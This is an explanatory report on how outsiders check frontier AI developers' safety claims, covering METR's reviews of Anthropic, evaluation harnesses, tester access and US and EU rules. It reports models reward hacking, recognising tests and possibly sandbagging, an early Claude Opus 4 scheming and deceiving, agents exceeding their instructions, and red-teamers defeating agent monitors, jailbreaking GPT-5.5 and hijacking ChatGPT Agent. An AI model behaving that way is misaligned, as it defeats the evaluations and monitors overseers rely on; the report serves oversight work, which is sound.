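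The reason a model is judged safe determines how long that judgment will hold. If it is safe because its goals are sound, there is some hope that a stronger model trained the same way will be safe too. If it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the next model may not be, and Anthropic's models have been improving quickly.

METR's three reviewers had less information this time. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions. Even this limited access was useful, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could not investigate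 further, and they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could show to be true or false, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A developer can report good scores on alignment tests, but its training may simply have taught the model to do well on them. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support either.

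Anthropic's eight claims are more structured than most, but they use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". As with environmental forecasts, a reviewer has to know what probability a phrase stands for to judge whether the claim was right.

### When the reviewer sees the evidence and the public doesn't

In October 2026 Anthropic changed its terms for independent evaluators, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to study the evidence and report their conclusions. Under the new terms it can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026),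 but it can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

By then METR was well into a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice and fix problems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks, until late October, and interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

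The team saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. METR called the access "unprecedented" (quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz, 2026). But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

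Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. They also guessed, with much less confidence, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

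METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

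The unredacted evidence is mainly an analysis of benchmark scores. From these scores alone, METR's best estimate was that progress had sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. Outsiders with only these figures can't tell how much weight to give the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

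Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, because publishing a detail that would help other laboratories go faster could increase the risk that METR was studying. But the same detail may be commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have a motive to hide it even if publishing it were harmless. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on both safety and commercial grounds and accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

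Redactions were a much smaller problem in 2025. METR examined what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had weighed them fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions small and justified. Anthropic had marked each one in the text, so readers knew where something was missing. Only a few mattered to METR's conclusions, including an estimate of how much more computing power Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model.

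The two reviews of autumn 2026 show that a developer's right to veto a review is a poor predictor of how much the public will learn. Anthropic had the right to block the October review but changed nothing in it. In November METR had far better access, but the public saw much less of the evidence it relied on. One remedy would be for a second group to check the review against the same unredacted evidence. This would protect Anthropic's secrets almost as well, without relying entirely on one team's judgement. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full document.

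The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but only someone with both versions could see how close the estimate was to two.

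METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have had less outside review of this kind. METR's list of published work up to November 2026 includes no review of a full risk report by either company. The closest equivalent at OpenAI is METR's review of the methods OpenAI used to test how dangerous gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, could become if someone retrained it for harmful purposes. METR published its recommendations and OpenAI's response in October 2025. METR had also used a checklist of assumptions, like the one it later gave Anthropic, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.

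In October 2026 an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that they had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. These exercises are narrower than a review of a whole safety case, but they produce new evidence. If a developer argues that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, an outsider who gets past the monitoring shows that this part of the argument is wrong.

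Google has taken part in one broader exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might escape the companies' control. METR's evidence included real incidents, which METR (2026) later charted by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Because this was METR's own assessment, it could ask questions that the companies had not raised. It did not test whether a safety case written by Google is sound.

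### Four levels of assurance

Saying that outsiders "reviewed" a model could mean that they read one document or that they spent months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to make the difference clear. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, so a high-level audit can still find that a model is dangerous.

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best of existing practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, auditors must get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company, including those from models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues wanted the leading developers to reach this level soon.

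At level 3, auditors take even less for granted, and at level 4 they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Neither level was feasible in January 2026, for technical and organisational reasons. Companies would have to work with auditors to develop and test the methods.

METR's October 2025 review seems to fit level 1, since it concerned two similar models and depended on Anthropic's answers. The November 2026 assessment had some features of level 2, such as extensive internal data and evidence about unreleased models, but it covered only one risk. Both fall far short of level 4. METR could notice that two of Anthropic's documents were inconsistent, but it could not establish that Anthropic had shown it every relevant document.

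Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically if one no longer holds. For the October 2026 review, the assumption to watch would be that Anthropic's models are still too limited to cause a catastrophe.

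## How can outsiders check an AI developer's capability evaluations?

METR judged Anthropic's models safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a conclusion that depends on capability evaluations. Outsiders can check these evaluations more directly than a safety argument, because they can run the model themselves. But they often have only days, and the test setup alone can change a model's score by tens of percentage points. Some models also recognise tests, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

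### From tasks to a threshold

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's computers, so it builds 50 practice networks and hides a file in each for the model to steal. These tasks have to resemble real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) suggests that reviewers ask whether such exercises test real hacking ability or only puzzle-solving.

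The developer then connects the model to the task through a "harness", the software that supplies its instructions and tools. A good harness also records what the model has already tried. Without that record, the model may lose track of its progress halfway through a long break-in and fail at something it could otherwise have done.

The developer must also decide how many attempts the model gets and how much text it may process in each. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, raised the budget in one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside testers, reports that performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A score that is still rising is only a lower bound on what the model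 can do. The cost of an attempt also matters. At $50 per attempt and a 2% success rate, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

A model can pass a task without doing it as intended. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An outsider who had only a list of passes and failures could not have made this correction.

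Finally, the developer needs a threshold. It might require stronger safeguards for any model that steals at least 20 of the 50 files. It should set the threshold before it sees the results, for the same reason that drug companies name their primary endpoint in advance.

Mistakes can push the score in either direction:

| Step | What can make the score too high | What can make it too low |
|---|---|---|
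| Tasks | The model saw the answers in training | Some tasks are impossible because a file is missing |
| Harness | The tester tuned it to these particular tasks | It lacks tools or memory that a real user would have |
| Attempts | The developer reports only the best of many runs | The budget runs out while the model is making progress |
| Scoring | Shortcuts count as successes | Refusals count as inability |

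Whether a developer benefits from a score that is too high or too low depends on the test. High scores in reasoning or coding help it sell the model, while low scores in hacking or biology help it argue that the model is safe to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model it released in September 2026, has results of both kinds. It advertises 99.9% on a reasoning test and 0% on a test of how often the model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible.

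These interests can affect the results even if nobody cheats. A team will probably keep improving the harness after a disappointing reasoning score, but it has less reason to do so after a reassuringly low hacking score. A verifier should therefore check reasoning evaluations for inflated scores and hacking evaluations for missed abilities.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs it, tests models with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own features for managing long tasks. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

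*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. The gap was wider for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's best scores as 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% with the standard harness. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 98.0% and 17.5%.

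Both scores are correct. The standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer gets. For a dangerous ability, the higher score matters more, because criminals can use those features too. If ARC-AGI-3 were a hacking test with a danger threshold of 80%, a developer could truthfully report 70.3% and then release a model that scores 100% with those features.

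Comparing scores from different harnesses can also mislead. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a gap of 92 percentage points, without showing which harness produced each score. The July score came from the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. On that harness, OpenAI's models still improved by 55 points, from about 8% to 63%.

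OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons require a standard approach without settings specific to one company. OpenAI now recommends in its guide that testers state what kind of claim they are testing and choose the harness to suit it. Comparing models requires using the same harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses, for all of them, while testing a claim about the most a model can do requires the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably have.

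The company also asks outside testers to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding tool. This should prevent some underestimates of their capabilities, but it also gives the company some influence over the method, so testers should be free to add their own harnesses.

### What 30 failures can prove

Suppose a model tries a dangerous task 30 times and never succeeds. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

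(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The model might therefore still succeed almost 10% of the time. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit on the success rate, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying, because at a success rate of 9.5%, ten attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

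The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test resembles what an attacker would do. More attempts reduce the role of luck, but they can't correct a bad setup. If the harness lacks a necessary tool, the model will fail whether it gets 30 attempts or 300. Failure at one dangerous task also doesn't rule out success at another.

### Four kinds of access

How much of a model testers can see partly determines what they can find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access to a model in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They treat information about the model separately, which other researchers call "outside-the-box" access.

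| Access | What the tester gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Finding abilities and weaknesses by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, and may retrain the model on chosen examples | Measuring rare answers, and drawing out abilities that training has hidden |
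| White-box | Can inspect and change all the model's internal calculations | Looking for hidden behaviour that questions alone would miss |
| Outside-the-box | Information on training data, safeguards and the developer's own tests | Finding gaps in the developer's tests and checking its claims |

Grey-box access, which lets a tester read the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs, can help when a test records zero successes. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester with black-box access would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer, but one with grey-box access could find it in a single attempt. This works less well for long tasks, which a model can complete in many different ways.

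Even with black-box access, testers may get different versions of a model. The public version may refuse a dangerous request that it could have fulfilled, so measuring the model's ability requires a version without the training to refuse or the filters that block requests. Testers also need the version that customers will use if they want to measure the safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers often get black-box access, limited technical information, and days instead of weeks to test. Apollo Research, a British group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.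 For many other models, nobody has disclosed how long outside testers had, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled with help from AI.

Access has improved in some respects. Since GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning where they needed it. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access may be enough for a minor update, but would reserve the deepest access for cases such as a sudden jump in ability or a release decision that depends on the result.

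Outside testers often can't publish their results freely. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5, and that no other report on its website had needed such approval. Anthropic later made a real concession by promising not to veto METR's publications.

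### What outside testers have found

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, found two security flaws while testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, its engineers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then showed they were wrong by combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

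In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It drew out forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long, multi-step tasks. The testers used Codex to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically. OpenAI concludes in its guide that a test of safeguards against experts must include attacks of this strength, because simpler prompts can support only a narrower claim.

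In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, said that its own staff had seen similar behaviour, and attributed most of the behaviour to a fault it had since mitigated. Apollo tested a version that Anthropic never released, but its finding came early enough for the company to act on it.

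Testers don't need the developer's permission to evaluate a model that anyone can download, and they already have white-box access to it. In September 2025 CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. But government testers can have interests of their own. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, promotes American industry, so someone else also needs to check its comparisons of American and foreign models.

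These cases show that outsiders can find important problems quickly. Readers can't infer from them how often outsiders disagree with developers, because several of the cases became public only through the developers' own documents.

### Models that recognise tests

A test often differs from ordinary use in ways that a model can detect. The files may be unusually tidy, the company in the task may not exist, or an opportunity to misbehave may be too convenient. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call "sandbagging". A language model can learn to detect tests from its training data without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do so.

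In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing. But the models were asked directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while working.

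In 2026, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would hide its abilities. It gave the model reason to believe that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of those abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, so there was little sign that it was hiding what it could do. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs, in 52% of samples, that the model suspected a test of its alignment. It found no such signs in comparison samples. The scores alone can't rule out that the model answered honestly because it suspected a test.

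A high score on a hacking test is good evidence of ability even if the model detected that it was being tested, because it can't score well on problems beyond its ability without cheating. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it can deliberately underperform.

Testers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but it might recognise one without writing that down. White-box access, which lets testers examine or alter a model's internal calculations, offers another check. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed some of the internal signals that seemed to represent awareness of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Apollo had already warned that the model's low rate of deception might partly reflect this awareness. Outside testers can seldom run experiments like Anthropic's,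 because developers rarely let them make such changes to a model.

### A trial with 153 novices

Even a perfect test of an AI model can't show how much the model would help a person. Models have outperformed experts on written biology tests, but a beginner in a laboratory also needs steady hands, familiarity with the equipment and the ability to ask the right question. The most direct way to measure how much a model helps is a randomised trial like those drug companies run.

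*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. The people judging success did not know which group a participant was in.

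Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people in either group succeeded that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6 times.

The AI group did slightly better on other measures. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a gap that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the analysis they had planned.

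The trial also revealed things a written test would have missed. The models often gave wrong details in the task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and many participants could not get accurate answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, participants with AI thought it was less useful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

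Such a trial takes a long time. This one had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, which would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended every session. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers had already released newer models. The result is about beginners who worked alone for two months with the AI of mid-2025, so it would be a mistake to apply it to the models of late 2026 or to people with more training.

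A developer can't run a trial like this before every release, but it could run one occasionally and use the results to calibrate faster tests. If models with high scores on a written test turned out to give little extra help in the laboratory, reviewers would know how far to discount such scores, at least until the models changed substantially.

### Security, cost and speed

Developers have published reasons both to invite outside testers and to limit their access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that outside assessments can find problems that internal teams overlook, but wants them to complement the developer's own checks, not replace them. It also wants testers to receive only the information they need.

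The most serious objection is security. A tester with access to a model that lacks safeguards could misuse it or let someone steal that access. Even the probabilities of a model's next words can reveal details of its design, and a tester who works for several companies could pass one company's secrets to another. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of hacking evaluations. It blamed the testers' configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities.

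Charnock and colleagues think precautions used in other industries can control most of the risk of leaks. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, give testers temporary accounts and a restricted connection, record everything they do, and have them read sensitive documents in a secure room. These measures mainly guard against people, so testers also need well-isolated computers to contain a model that might leave its test environment, and an inexperienced group may not have them.

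Testing also takes staff time and computing power, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do it well. It suggests that testers who can't repeat everything focus on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. This saves money but could miss the worst underestimates. If a broken test harness gave a dangerous model a score of zero, the result would be far from the threshold and might surprise nobody. Testers would have some chance of finding such an error if they also repeated a random sample of the other tests, as the back-checkers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

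The argument about speed is partly commercial, because a four-week test can delay a release, and partly technical, because the developer may change the model during those weeks and release something different from what the testers saw. Testers could reduce both problems by developing their methods on an early version and repeating the most important tests on the final one. They would still need enough time at the end to investigate unexpected results.

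A developer can sometimes help a tester without sharing confidential information. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI assured it in writing that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR had to take OpenAI's word for this, but the assurance was specific enough that anyone who later saw the internal results could check it.

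## What do laws and agreements require for verifying AI developers' claims?

Most binding rules on frontier AI make developers publish or report their own claims. Of the three US states with frontier AI safety laws, only Illinois also requires an outside audit. The European Union's voluntary code asks for outside evaluators. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. The most detailed plan for verification, the FRONTIER Act, was still a bill in Congress at the start of December 2026.

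### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, but the Act doesn't require developers to hire an outside evaluator.

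The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. This exemption saves scarce testers from repeating work on minor updates. But the developer decides whether the new model is similar, and that may be the claim that most needs checking.

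Developers can also skip independent evaluation if they look for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find none. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. A company that uses either exception must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, so officials can notice if a developer uses the exceptions repeatedly.

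### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and report on the risks of each new model. They must also tell a state office about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The report on each new model must say how much the company used outside evaluators, but a company can comply by saying it used none.

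SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Someone has to discover the falsehood before the state can fine a developer, and without an audit, that person is most likely to be an employee. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. This could matter a good deal because employees can know about a danger long before regulators do. Boeing engineers knew about the danger of MCAS years before the FAA did.

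New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It doesn't require an audit either.

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis from shortly before the governor was due to sign the bill. All three states have now enacted their laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

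Stricter proposals have mostly failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, became law. But Utah's HB 286, a modest bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports, died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

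### State experiments with private verifiers

Other states have considered licensing private verifiers, or IVOs. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let IVOs certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over injuries. The bill stalled in the state senate's appropriations committee and never became law.

The legal protection was meant to persuade developers to volunteer for verification. It would also have given them a reason to look for a lenient verifier, and a mistaken certificate could have weakened an injured person's legal claim. A state could avoid this by requiring verification, as Illinois has done with audits, instead of rewarding it.

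Connecticut has chosen to pilot the IVO idea, while Virginia has chosen to study it. Unlike a study, a pilot can show whether competent verifiers apply and whether developers give them the access they need. Neither will show much about how an IVO behaves when a large client threatens to leave.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a set of safety commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes them as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

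The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | End of December 2026 |
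| A public plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and make sure the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

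A company can keep its first promise about auditors by signing a contract on 31 December. As Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditor is also due a month before the minimum standards, which are internal. The same company could therefore write the standards, choose and pay the auditor, and have its own directors review the result.

The accord doesn't define an independent auditor, so a consultancy that helped design a company's controls could apparently audit them too, roughly as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, even though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do the work.

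Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The deadlines make it easy for journalists and employees to notice if a company hasn't hired an auditor, but they won't be able to tell whether an auditor hired on time did anything useful.

### Federal testing before release

An executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A government tester has two advantages over an auditor hired under the accord: the developer doesn't choose or pay it, and it can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and hacking that a private firm may not have.

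But a developer can refuse to take part, so the reviews are likely to cover careful companies more often than careless ones. A company with a worrying model has a reason to release it without a review. Officials who need a company's goodwill to review its next model may also hesitate to insist on more time or deeper access. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes strengthening Executive Order 14409, argues that nobody should have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs only because they trust institutions.

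### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would turn several of these promises into duties. Its name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, developed it from a draft they had released in June. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each of which must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it:

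| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed IVO |

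A developer may not knowingly make a false statement in its report on a new model or "convey a false impression", which could cover a statement that is literally true but misleading. The developer has a defence if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable.

For an annual compliance audit, a large developer would hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the records it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read them on site without copying them or taking notes. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

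This audit would not establish whether the framework is any good, so a company that promised to test its models for one hour and did so would pass. To address this, the bill would have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days.

The bill is unclear about how much of the audit report the government would see. One clause gives officials a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted version of anything it redacts for publication. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI companies, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted some of its auditing provisions clarified.

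An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework, management and safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. The June draft would have required every large developer to have one. In a Q&A from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the sponsors argue that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technologies as the AI companies.

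To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods for the Under Secretary's approval. Different IVOs could get different methods approved, which might advance the science but could also let a developer pick the IVO whose method suits its model best.

An IVO would apply an unusual standard, under which a developer passes if its precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. For example, a hypothetical model might bring $20 billion of benefits a year but risk a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster were one in 100 a year, the expected annual loss would be $10 billion and the developer would still pass. It would fail only if the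 chance were above one in 50, because the expected loss would then exceed the $20 billion of benefits.

An IVO would therefore need a forecast of benefits as well as risks, and developers in other industries have a poor record of forecasting benefits. It would also have to decide how much risk a large benefit can justify, a choice that Kalkar and colleagues wanted lawmakers to make.

The developer must give its IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It may impose security rules only if they are narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The IVO's report must describe any material limits on its access. This disclosure requirement resembles Kalkar and colleagues' idea that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding.

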